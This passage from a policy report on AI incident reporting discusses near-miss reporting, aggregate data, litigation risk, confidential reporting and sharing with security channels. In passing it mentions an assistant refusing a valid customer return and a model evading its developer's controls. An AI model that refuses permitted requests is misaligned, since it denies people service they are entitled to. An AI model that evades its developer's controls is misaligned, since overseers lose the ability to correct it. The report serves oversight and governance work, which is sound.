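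The case for reporting near misses is that they reveal a weakness before it seriously hurts anyone. In the earlier example, employees approved three bad refunds and stopped forty. A rule that requires reports only after serious harm also gives the authorities the least information about the newest systems, which haven't had time to cause much.

The objection is that requiring a form for every near miss would create too much paperwork. The company would file 43 reports instead of three, its employees would have less time for repairs, and officials might overlook an important report among thousands of trivial ones. A vague duty to report would make this worse, because a cautious company would report everything. Companies could also reduce their workload by looking less hard for near misses, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

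Hennis, whose company sells AI compliance training, points out that near misses do not appear in the AI Act but appear three times in the EU's Code of Practice, in measures on identifying and reassessing risks. In a serious incident report, the provider must describe any pattern revealed by monitoring that is probably connected to the incident, and may use aggregate data on near misses to do so.

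For near misses, aggregate data seem a better basis for a general rule than individual reports. A company could report serious incidents one by one and send a yearly table of near misses by type, showing which safeguard stopped each type and how much the system was used. This would add little work for a company with a decent log. The table would leave out many details, so an authority should be able to ask for individual records. A few kinds of near miss, such as a model evading its developer's controls, are alarming enough to justify an immediate report.

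CSET proposes combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from citizens. People who use a company's system may notice harm that the company has missed or would rather not report, though they rarely know the model version or why a safeguard failed.

### Lawsuits and confidentiality

A detailed record can help a company prevent incidents, but it can also help someone sue the company over one that has already happened. For example, a customer's lawyer could use H-01 to show that the shop knew in March that refunds could go to strangers, that it considered an alert to finance and decided against it, and that the head of operations accepted the remaining risk.

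To make companies less afraid to report, the Code of Practice states that a report of a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but act legal says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, it only prevents the act of reporting from being treated as a sign of fault. The facts in the report could still show that the company was at fault.

Writing less down is a poor way to reduce legal risk, because customers, employees and payment records can still provide evidence of what happened. A company without records also can't show that it tested its safeguards or acted quickly once it learned of a problem. It is safer to write records that stand up to a hostile reader. They should state facts, such as "The tool sent the code to an address that nobody had checked", and leave out verdicts such as "we were reckless about gift cards", which an engineer may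 write in frustration and which may be wrong. Companies should get legal advice on how to handle sensitive investigations before one begins.

Security teams already share more information than most teams. McGregor said in his workshop talk that AI security is technically and bureaucratically hard but "commercially simpler", and that companies collaborate on it to make their products more secure. It is also more comfortable for a company to warn others about an attacker than to describe how its own product hurt a customer.

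McGregor also argued that some misuse can be treated as a security problem. It is a security incident when a hosted model serves a request it isn't supposed to serve, so companies could use existing security channels when somebody gets past a model's guardrails. Those channels wouldn't help with I-09, in which the assistant refused a valid return and no attacker was involved. His list of next steps for governments included common data fields and standards for incident management, which would make it easier to exchange records through any channel.

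Another option is a confidential reporting system for AI, modelled on the NASA aviation system described earlier. It could let an engineer report a near miss without naming the customer or risking a fine for the company.

If reports are confidential, however, outsiders can't check them, injured people may never learn what happened, and a company could use a promise of immunity to avoid paying for serious harm. The protection should therefore cover the report and the person who made it, but not release the company from responsibility for the harm. A customer who lost 90 euros should still get the money back, and the authorities should still receive any report the law requires.

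NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly separates information sharing from incident reporting. It describes sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention, and reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority.

The company can use the same internal record for both purposes by preparing two versions of it. For the weight theft, the authority would get the dates, the harm and the corrective actions, with names where the law requires them. Other developers would get the method of attack and the safeguard that failed, soon enough to check their own systems. ETSI's directory has an optional field for access restrictions, such as "Members only", so a group of companies could list a collection of shared records there without making its contents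 public.
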